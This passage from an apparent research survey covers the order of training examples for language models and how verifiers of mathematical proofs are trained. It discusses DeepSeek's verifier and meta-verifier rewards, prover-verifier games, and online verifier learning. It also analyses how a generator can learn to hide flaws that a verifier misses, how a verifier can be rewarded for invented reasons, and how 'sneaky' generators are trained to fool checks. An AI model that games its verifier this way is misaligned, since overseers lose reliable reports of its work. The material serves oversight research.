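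The schedules also changed how often the models trained on each level. With the arithmetic chains, a schedule that started with the easiest level and added harder ones took about 41% of its examples from the easiest level and 7% from the hardest. Random sampling took 20% from each level. A benefit from the order and a harm from the mix may have cancelled out, but this would have to happen across several schedules, models and tasks.

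Mordig and colleagues caution that order might matter for much larger models, for natural problems whose difficulty is less clear-cut, or for curricula that adapt to the model's performance. They fixed the amount of training and mainly compared final accuracy, so they could have missed one order teaching the models faster than another. The learning curves they published for random sampling and one easy-to-hard schedule show no consistent difference.

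### Results that change with the task

Others have found that order matters, but that the best order depends on the circumstances. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They sorted the problems by ten measures, including the number of reasoning steps, how often the model already solved the problem, and how confident it was in its answer. They trained on each sequence forwards and backwards, and compared the results with those from a shuffled set.

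The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved after training on examples sorted by number of reasoning steps. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | Test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
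| Gemma 4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama 8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Putting the longest problems first gave the best result on GSM8K for all three models. On MATH, two models did best with the shortest problems first, and the third with shuffled data.

Many of these differences could be chance. Each test had 512 problems, so two equally good models could differ by about six points on GSM8K. Only Llama's gain of 8.4 points over shuffled data is clearly larger, and it is one of 300 comparisons with shuffled data across all the measures, models and tests. It is also hard to draw a general rule from the paper, because Jia and colleagues write in their introduction that harder tasks often favour starting with hard problems, but conclude from the results for problem difficulty that starting with easy problems works better on the harder tests.

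Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such reversals. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three tasks, with the following accuracy:

| Task | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, half random | Random | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 1,000 |
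| Arithmetic word problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 200 |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 200 |

They argue that the best schedule depends on whether training on hard examples also helps with easy ones. Training changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current examples. If *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the gradients for difficulty levels *i* and *j*, a small step on level *j* reduces the loss on level *i* by an amount proportional to their dot product. Dividing by the reduction from a step on level *i* itself gives the *relative transfer*:

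$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for easy examples is (2, 0). If the gradient for hard examples is (1, 1), the relative transfer to easy examples is 2/4, so a step on hard examples improves performance on easy ones half as much as a step on easy examples does. If the gradient for hard examples is instead (−1, 2), the relative transfer is −2/4, and each step on hard examples undoes some of what the model learned earlier from easy ones.

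Ding and Ye found that training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles transferred strongly to easier ones. A model can therefore finish its training on hard puzzles without forgetting the easy ones, which is consistent with easy-to-hard order working well on that task. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where mixing in examples from earlier levels would help prevent forgetting.

The explanation is plausible, but with 200 test problems, chance could easily produce two of the three results it explains, the four-point lead in arithmetic and the three-point lead in programming. The Sudoku result is firmer. Ding and Ye also built a schedule that re-estimates relative transfer every 25 steps and adjusts the mix of levels to match. It scored higher than all three fixed schedules on every task (23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%), but its gains can't be credited to order alone because it also changes how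 often the model sees each level.

### Reordering the text used for pretraining

Before this fine-tuning, developers *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model usually sees each passage only once, which might make the order matter more.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, most with half a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of text. They ranked the text by properties such as length, vocabulary variety and readability. Many of the resulting curricula matched the best score from random order in 18% to 45% fewer steps. With strict sorting, however, the lead shrank towards the end of training, and most models finished level with random order or slightly above it.

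Sorting also puts the highest-scoring text last, and some of that text may be bad. Stopping training at the model's best point would then filter out poor data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking the text a model had seen before its best point, shuffling it and training a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on the full dataset in random order, but worse than the original model, which saw the text in sorted order. So some of the benefit came from filtering and some from the order.

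The gain lasted longer when the curriculum was used as a warm-up, followed by another 10 billion tokens in random order. The best of these models, which continued from the best checkpoint of the warm-up, scored 3.5% higher than one trained in random order throughout. Continuing from the last checkpoint instead gave a 2.6% gain. Larger models, with one and three billion parameters, also benefited from a warm-up.

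In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters for much longer. Every model was given the same 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how many different verbs a passage contains. The smallest models were therefore trained on over 20,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments.

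The orders gave similar results for the first 60 billion tokens. Later, the small models trained in random order became unstable. In models of up to 70 million parameters, gradients varied more from batch to batch, and in models of up to 160 million, the final layer used fewer and fewer directions, a sign that it had run out of capacity. The sorted orders largely avoided both problems. By 410 million parameters, most of the difference between random and sorted orders had disappeared. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the order based on verbs, it lost much of its advantage in accuracy, so the direction of the sorting mattered too.

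Models with similar overall accuracy could still differ widely on particular skills. On average across model sizes, the verb order improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about nine percentage points. The order based on common words reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri note that sorting also changed when the models saw each source of text. For example, sorting by word frequency put much of the computer code early and much of the ordinary web text late, which may explain the second result. If sequencing affects verifiers in the same way, two verifiers with equal accuracy could miss different kinds of errors.

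### Order within a single proof

A developer can also reorder the steps inside each training example. *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024) argues that each step should come after the steps that help a model work it out. Textbooks often do the opposite. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a book may first rewrite it as (x² + 4x + 4) + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then say that squares are never negative. The first line makes little sense to someone who doesn't yet know where the proof is going.

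An and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 short Lean proofs in propositional logic and tested it on another 1,000 theorems. They trained one version of the model on the proofs in their original order and another on the same proofs with the tactics reversed. The original order improved the rate of successful proofs by 11 percent, though they do not state whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. On a looser measure, which ignored mistakes in the model's statements of what remained to be proved, the improvement was 20 percent.

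The comparison is between a natural order and a complete reversal, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from rewriting textbook proofs. An and colleagues list nine proofs with delayed insights in the first two chapters of a graduate textbook. They give this as 17.3% of the nontrivial proofs, although nine out of their stated total of 57 would be 15.8%.

Their second experiment shows why order matters within an example. They trained models to multiply two four-digit numbers and show their work. Models that learned to write the steps before the answer did much better than those that learned to write the answer first, which got every test problem wrong. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can't use working that comes after the answer. Models trained on the reversed order also learned the easiest step more slowly, which was splitting a number such as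 2,345 into thousands, hundreds, tens and ones. An and colleagues suggest that these models initially relied on the answer and the later working to predict this step, although neither was relevant to it. The same pattern appeared in a model trained from scratch, so habits from pretraining can't be the main cause.

The order of steps within an example can matter even if the order of whole examples does not, because it changes what the model has to predict at each point. It may also matter for verifiers, since training a verifier to give its verdict before its reasons resembles training a model to give the answer before the working, though An and colleagues did not test this.

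### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since several of the positive results come from small tests and many comparisons. But chance doesn't explain the parity theorem or the pretraining results.

Order may matter when hard examples teach the learner nothing at first. This happens in the parity task. Aygün and colleagues' provers, which learned from their own successes, also stalled when the next theorem was too hard. In Mordig and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the four models in the table above already solved between 39% and 98% of the longest arithmetic chains in the training range before training, so random batches contained useful examples from the start.

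The closest they came to a real gap was Llama 1B on sums of ten quantities, where its success rate began at 4% and reached 94% with either order. But 4% is still enough to learn from. A model making 16 independent attempts at such a problem would have a 48% chance of solving it at least once, and the easier sums in the same batches would help too. This explanation applies less well to fine-tuning on worked solutions, which break a hard problem into steps that a model may already be able to learn, so it doesn't account for the differences that Jia and colleagues or Ding and Ye found.

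Another possibility is that order matters more when the learner stores reusable tools. Peano's agent learned faster with a dependency order, but it was also building tactics it needed for later problems. LeanAgent trained only network weights, and its curriculum gave inconsistent results in theorem proving. Language models trained in random order see easy and hard problems together throughout training, so they have less need to learn one before the other.

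Model size explains some of the pretraining results but not the overall pattern. Elgaar and Amiri found that the differences had shrunk once models reached 410 million parameters, but Zhang and colleagues found gains at three billion. Jia and colleagues reported their largest gain on GSM8K for their largest model.

The difference between speed and final accuracy explains more. If two orders lead to the same accuracy at different speeds, researchers who stop training early will find a benefit that those who train for longer won't. This explanation fits Peano, where both agents eventually learned every kind of problem, and the strict sorting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It also fits the parity task, because Abbe and colleagues' network could learn the function from a million examples without sparse inputs. It doesn't fit the warm-up results as well, because those models kept their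 lead through another 10 billion tokens.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all four explanations. Researchers would generate one set of problems and train models on it in three orders: easy to hard, hard to easy and random. They would repeat this at three difficulty settings, with the untrained model solving about half of the hardest problems, about one in 25, or fewer than one in 10,000. Only some of the models would be able to save and reuse solved subproblems. The researchers would use several model sizes and train each model until its accuracy stopped improving.

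If easy-to-hard order helps by providing an early learning signal, it should do better only at the third difficulty setting. If reusable tools matter, the gap between orders should be larger for models that can save solutions. If model size matters, the gap should shrink in larger models, and if order affects only learning speed, the learning curves should separate and then meet. With about 2,200 test problems, a three-point difference would be about twice its standard error, but each version would also need several training runs with different random seeds.

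This experiment would test verifiers if the model judged solutions instead of solving problems. It would go further than the existing ordering test on a reward model, which is a verifier that gives scores instead of verdicts. The researchers would need to count false positives separately for each type of error to find any types the verifier tends to miss.

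## Training a verifier in stages

Training a model to produce good work does not reliably make it good at judging work. A developer who wants a verifier therefore has to train the model to judge, and has to choose what training comes before and after.

### Producing and judging as separate skills

Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained by rewarding correct final answers often accept mathematical proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found faults. The generator could often fix the faults once the verifier pointed them out.

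Rewarding only final answers may encourage invalid reasoning, because a wrong method can give a right answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4, so the solution would earn full reward.

The gap also appears in work that has no final answer to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two model-written AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only confident preferences in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

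Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and reported scores for leading models go as low as about 41%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank the models. It is better evidence of a gap between models and researchers, though Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, so it did much worse when comparing two answers to the same question. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and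 that Fable 5 had little room to reason and no web search.

Models do better at designing research. On *TasteVal* (2026), which tests experiment design, the best model beat the human experts. The two tests use different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Direct training can improve judgment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested models on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated for novelty, feasibility and probability. The best existing reward model agreed with the scientists 49% to 55% of the time, depending on the quality rated. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on such ratings in biology, agreed 62% to 69% of the time.

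### DeepSeek's first stage

Shao and colleagues trained their verifier before their generator. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0.

The verifier started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on mathematics and programming. It learned by reinforcement learning to write a list of issues followed by a score. If *s* is the mathematician's score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the reward is

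$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot(1-|s'-s|),$$

where *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends on the score the verifier gives but not on the issues it lists, so a verifier can earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason.

### Checking the verifier's reasons

To fix this, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to score the verifier's analyses as well. They used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the issues in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score for the analysis, *R*_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

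$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot(1-|s'-s|)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

For example, the mathematicians might score a proof 0.5 because it omits an easy case. The table shows what three analyses of that proof would earn, with plausible values for *R*_meta.

| The verifier's analysis | *s*′ | Reward without the meta-verifier | *R*_meta | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the omitted case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
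| Invents an algebra mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the omitted case but calls it fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without the meta-verifier, the invented mistake earns twice as much as the exaggerated but real one.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Training rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier scored highly, so some rise was almost certain, and mathematicians might have found a smaller one.

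The meta-verifier mainly examines the issues that the verifier reports, so it does more to discourage invented faults than to help the verifier find real ones it missed. The penalty for accepting a bad proof (a false positive) still comes from the mathematicians' scores.

### Turning the verifier into a generator

The generator starts from the trained verifier's weights. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and the verifier judges both. The reward is

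$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=(1-|s'-s|)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here *R*_*Y* is the verifier's score *s* for the proof, *s*′ is the score the generator gave itself, and *R*_meta now rates the generator's assessment. The reward works as intended if the verifier is right, but differently if the verifier misses a flaw. The table assumes that the layout is correct and that *R*_meta is 1 whenever the two scores match.

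| Proof and self-assessment | *s* | *s*′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, and the generator calls it correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed proof, and the generator admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed proof, but the generator calls it correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses, and the generator calls the proof correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses, but the generator admits it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

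Admitting a flaw earns the generator 0.24 more than hiding it if the verifier catches the flaw, and 0.24 less if the verifier misses it. Training can therefore teach the generator to overlook the same errors the verifier misses, and any fault in the first stage can carry over into the second.

### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for mathematicians to find and label. DeepSeek's solution was to let the verifier examine each proof many times. The procedure for labelling a proof has three steps:

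1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

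Suppose *n* is 8, *k* is 2, and five analyses score a proof 1, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that gave a 0, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of those two, the proof goes to a mathematician or is thrown away. If it rejects all three analyses that scored the proof below 1, the label is 1.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' labels. It works best for flaws that the verifier finds occasionally. If one confirmed report is enough and each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 32 analyses will find it about 97% of the time. But if the verifier never notices a type of flaw, more analyses won't help, and every proof with only that type of flaw will be labelled correct in the training data.

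Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These grades are better evidence than the comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those comparisons and DeepSeek had trained only its own generator to satisfy that verifier.

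The results show that the whole procedure can produce a strong generator. Shao and colleagues tested only one order of stages, so their results can't establish that verification has to come first.

### Six schedules for a judging model

In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested the order of examples within a single stage. They trained models to write out their reasoning before comparing or scoring answers in 72 languages. They used supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, with reasoning from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

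They tried six schedules:

- a random order
- easy to hard
- hard to easy
- English examples first, followed by the full multilingual set, with both parts shuffled
- English examples from easy to hard, followed by the other languages from easy to hard
- the reverse of that order

They measured difficulty by how often a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the right verdict in five attempts. When two examples tied, the longer one counted as harder.

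Training on examples ordered from easy to hard, the conventional curriculum, gave the best results on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. Anugraha and colleagues then used that order for their main models. This is the most direct evidence that example order may matter for a model that judges answers.

This is still one comparison on one validation set. If all six schedules were equally good and chance typically moved each one's score by about a percentage point, the best would still score about 1.3 points above the average of the six. The null results for models that solve problems are another reason to repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

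The schedule also covered only part of the range of difficulty. Anugraha and colleagues removed every example that GPT-OSS-20B got right in all five attempts, so even the "easy" examples were ones it got wrong at least once. They also kept only examples for which GPT-OSS-120B reached the right verdict under all three combinations of prompt and reasoning language they tried. The result therefore applies to the order of moderately hard examples, and starting with very easy ones could have a different effect.

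Sorting by difficulty probably changed the order of subjects too. About half the examples concern safety and a tenth test general knowledge. The researchers chose the harder examples from these two groups, but in the others, such as programming and everyday preferences, they kept every example that passed the filters. Training from easy to hard may therefore have put more of the safety examples late in training.

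HelpSteer3 also can't measure false positives, because the model only chooses the better of two answers and doesn't decide whether either is acceptable. A verifier trained on one schedule could therefore rank answers best but be worse than others at rejecting bad ones.

### Verifying before, after or alongside generating

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to DeepSeek's choice to put verification first. The researchers trained one copy of each of three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. Both copies trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps.

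For the second copy, the model attempts each problem eight times, and a program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. The system then builds a batch with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and rewards the model for telling them apart. Without this balance, the model could earn high rewards early on by rejecting everything, because a weak model gets most problems wrong.

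The table shows how often each copy correctly judged solutions by a different model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model equally good at verifying solutions. Their results clearly support this for the two smaller models, but learning to solve improved the largest model's verification almost as much as learning to verify did, so the gap might close as models grow.

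In the other direction, learning to judge improved problem solving about as much as learning to solve did. Chen and colleagues then tried several ways of combining the two kinds of training. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across six mathematics tests.

| Training schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
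| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases of solving and judging | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternation did best overall, though judging alone did equally well for the 3B model. Judging first and then solving gave almost the same result as judging alone, so the 600 steps of solving added little. Most of the differences are small. The 7B model scored lower when it did both in every step, but more than three quarters of that drop comes from one contest, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

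This experiment can't settle which skill should come first, because none of the schedules put solving before judging. Also, the scores measure how well the models solve problems, and the schedule that produces the best generator may not produce the best verifier. The 600 steps of learning to solve could make a model forget some of what it learned about judging.

Selecting examples also creates a curriculum. Chen and colleagues discard a problem if all eight attempts fail, because they consider it too hard to be useful. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time is discarded in about two thirds of cases. The model therefore practises judging mostly on problems it can often solve, and harder ones enter the data as it improves. The early training data contains few of its wrong solutions to the hardest problems.

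Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to train on such problems. A model that can't find the mistake in a solution often can when it also sees a correct solution. They therefore ran two copies of the same model, one with a reference solution and one without. The copy without the solution wrote a verdict and feedback, and training moved its word-by-word predictions towards those of the copy that had it. A second reward encouraged correct verdicts.

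In a test of the resulting verifier, a generator could revise its work for up to 20 rounds. The generator, Qwen3 8B, almost never solved the "hardest" problems alone and solved the "hard" ones less than a fifth of the time. With the trained verifier, it solved 5.5% of the hardest problems and 27.4% of the hard ones. A model four times as large solved 2.7% and 17.8% without a verifier.

Several simpler methods of training the verifier did much worse. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and supervised fine-tuning on the informed copy's feedback did not help. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning fails because the verifier learns to continue text written by the informed copy, but later has to continue its own.

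Wu and Raghunathan also tried a reward from a meta-verifier, as DeepSeek had done, and found little effect. This doesn't refute DeepSeek's result, because they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's specially trained meta-verifier, and they measured solved problems, while DeepSeek measured the quality of the analyses. But it does mean that analyses can look better without leading to better solutions.

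Unlike most of this work, the study reports something close to a false positive rate, the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, this proportion was three to five times as high for the trained one.

DeepSeek trained a verifier first and then trained a strong generator starting from it. Wu and Raghunathan also tried the opposite order. In one experiment, they trained a generator until it stopped improving, then turned a copy of it into a verifier. Using that verifier brought a clear further gain over letting the generator check itself. Nobody has compared the two orders with the same model and data.

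In the last stage, they froze the verifier and trained the generator on the verifier's feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the hard and hardest groups combined.

| Training for the generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Further training with feedback from itself | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Further training with feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

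Training the verifier first helped less than one might expect. Without a trained verifier, feedback from the generator itself gave about 80% of the gain on first attempts and about 70% of the gain after revision. Most of the benefit came from practising revision, so a developer could start that practice before the verifier is ready. The trained verifier makes more difference over many rounds, however.

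### Learning from easy cases to judge hard ones

Both methods need correct answers to the training problems. For many of the tasks that developers most want to verify, people can label only the easier cases, so developers have to train the verifier on those and then use it to judge harder ones.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained verifiers on competition mathematics, using human labels for the easier problems only, and then used them to score solutions to the harder ones. The verifiers transferred well enough to help generators with the harder problems. With one of these verifiers choosing among 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a standard set of 500 problems.

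Choosing the best of many solutions is easier than deciding whether to accept a single one. A verifier that scores every wrong solution 0.8 and every correct one 0.9 will always choose a correct solution if there is one, but if it accepts everything above 0.5, it will accept every wrong solution too. Success at choosing is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will produce few false positives on hard tasks.

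Later work has been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that transfer between levels of difficulty was often limited, and that training on only easy or only hard examples did not bring consistent gains across the whole range. They studied models that answer questions, so their result may not hold for verifiers.

A verifier may have particular trouble if hard work contains new kinds of error. Easy proofs are short, and many of their errors are slips in calculation. A hard proof can fail because it uses a lemma outside the conditions in which the lemma holds. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of slips but only 20% of misused lemmas, and that all errors are of these two kinds. If slips make up nine tenths of the errors in easy proofs but three tenths of those in hard proofs, the verifier catches 87.5% of errors in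 easy proofs and 42.5% in hard ones, even though its ability to recognise each kind of error hasn't changed.

DeepSeek's automatic labels and Wu and Raghunathan's reference solutions both extend training to harder cases. Automatic labels don't require a known solution, but the verifier must sometimes find the error on its own. If it never does, a reference solution can still expose the error, provided someone has already solved the problem.

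Wu and Raghunathan also showed that a verifier can be smaller than the generator it checks. With a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, the 8-billion-parameter generator solved 26.4% of the hard problems, compared with 27.4% with a trained verifier of its own size. This is a different kind of transfer, because the small verifier had trained on hard problems with reference solutions. The result suggests that a lack of suitable training examples can limit a verifier more than its size does.

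### Training against deliberate deception

A verifier can also be trained on wrong solutions that a generator has written to fool it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced *prover-verifier games*, in which the "prover" is a generator, not a system that searches for formal proofs. The prover is trained to get its claim accepted whether or not it is true, while the verifier is trained to judge the claim correctly.

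The outcome depends on which side commits to a strategy first. Suppose 60 of every 100 claims are true. If the generator commits first, it can attach the same vague argument to every claim. The arguments then don't indicate which claims are true, so the verifier does best by accepting every claim, including the 40 false ones. If the verifier commits first to accepting only claims with evidence it can check, the generator does best by supplying that evidence whenever it exists. The verifier then accepts the 60 true claims and rejects the rest. Anil and colleagues prove that some versions of the game, including versions in which the verifier commits first, lead to reliable verification, and that others do not.

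This argument is about committing to a strategy first, which is not quite the same as training first. A neural network trained for a short time may have blind spots, so freezing it early commits it to a poor check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and primary-school word problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a "helpful" generator to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one to write convincing wrong solutions. Over several rounds of this training, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful generator's solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time.

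DeepSeek's system has no generator that tries to deceive the verifier. The verifier trains on mistakes from honest attempts, so its training data may lack errors that are rare in such attempts but easy to produce on purpose. A sneaky generator requires an independent source of correct answers, because its false solutions count as successes only if they are known to be false. Such answers exist for primary-school problems but not for open research questions.

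### A stage plan for a verifier

The plan below combines these findings. "Tested" means that researchers compared the step with an alternative, not that they tested its place in the sequence.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with a model already trained to reason about the subject. | Practised but untested | Shao and colleagues started this way but compared no other starting point. |
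| 2. Train it to judge solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. | Tested, except for the equal numbers | Chen and colleagues found that this beat training it to solve problems, though only barely for the largest model. |
| 3. Put easier examples before harder ones. | Tested | Anugraha and colleagues found this order best of six, on one validation set. |
| 4. Teach it to locate errors, using a copy that can see a correct solution. | Tested | Wu and Raghunathan found that this beat rewarding verdicts alone. |
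| 5. Have a meta-verifier check its reasons. | Tested, with conflicting results | Shao and colleagues report better analyses, but Wu and Raghunathan found little effect with a substitute. |
| 6. Add wrong solutions written to fool it. | Tested | Kirchner and colleagues did this with primary-school mathematics. |
| 7. Measure false positives on hard cases, separately for each type of error. | Inferred | A verifier's errors can carry over to the generator it trains. |
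| 8. Freeze it and use its feedback to train the generator. | Tested | Wu and Raghunathan found that this beat continuing ordinary training. |

The order of steps 2 and 4 would be worth testing. Shao and colleagues trained their verifier first on scores and later on the quality of its reasons, whereas Wu and Raghunathan trained verdicts and feedback together. A verifier that learns verdicts first might pick up shortcuts, such as rejecting long solutions, and later learn to invent reasons for those verdicts. Learning to locate errors first might prevent this, but it might also make the verifier report faults in correct work. Researchers could train the same model in both orders and with the two steps mixed, using the same examples and number of updates, and count false positives and false negatives separately.

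## Updating a verifier as the systems it checks improve

A verifier learns from mistakes that a generator has made. When developers train that generator further or replace it, the verifier may face mistakes that were rare or missing in its training data. Developers can leave the verifier as it is, retrain it from time to time on new outputs, or train it together with the generator.

### What the theory promises

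The simplest guarantee that Balcan and colleagues prove is for a verifier that makes no mistakes on enough random examples. If a verifier errs on more than a fraction ε of the solutions from some source, the chance that it gets *m* random examples right is at most (1 − ε)^*m*. With |*H*| candidate verifiers, the chance that at least one such verifier gets them all right is at most |*H*|(1 − ε)^*m*. Setting this bound below δ and solving for *m* gives the required number of examples.

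For infinite collections of verifiers, log|*H*| is replaced by the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the collection is. The number of examples needed then grows only logarithmically with the length of the longest solution, so if a generator starts writing longer solutions, that change alone requires few extra examples.

A generator that makes different mistakes is a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that new solutions come from the same source as the training examples. If a new generator often makes a mistake that the verifier misses and that used to be rare, the verifier's error rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed, as in the earlier example of easy and hard proofs.

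Balcan and colleagues' stronger "trustable" verifier avoids this problem. On most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, whichever generator wrote it. In the easier version, the learner receives random problems, each with a short list of correct solutions from a trusted source. The verifier only has to accept the listed solutions, so the learner doesn't need examples of a particular generator's mistakes. If the set of possible reasoning steps is finite, the number of training problems needed again grows only with log|*H*|.

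The lists are hard to get because most real problems have too many correct solutions to write down. With one random correct solution per problem, the requirement can grow in proportion to |*H*|, as described earlier. Even with the lists, the guarantee assumes that new problems resemble the training problems, but people tend to give stronger generators harder problems.

### Learning from cases as they arrive

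*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source. Its verifier judges a sequence of solutions that can change in any way, including in response to its verdicts. After each solution, the verifier learns where the first faulty step was, and the aim is to limit its total number of mistakes.

A simple strategy shows why this is possible. Suppose there are a million candidate verifiers and one is perfect. The learner judges each step by a majority vote of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever the order of the cases.

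Ruling out all false positives is much harder. To do so, the learner must accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. Each false negative might eliminate just one candidate, so the learner could make 999,999 of them. *Verify to Amplify* works out the best possible trade-off between these extremes and finds that allowing one more false positive can sometimes prevent arbitrarily many false negatives.

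The paper also compares this kind of learning with training on recordings of an expert verifier. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings don't include the generator's responses to wrong rejections. A learned verifier will sometimes reject a correct step, and the generator may respond with a new argument that has a kind of hidden error missing from the recordings. For the same number of examples, training on recordings can raise the false positive rate by a factor proportional to the VC dimension.

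This is a strong argument for training a verifier on the cases its own verdicts produce. But someone must supply the right verdicts for those cases, which gets harder as generators improve.

### Where the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 comes from

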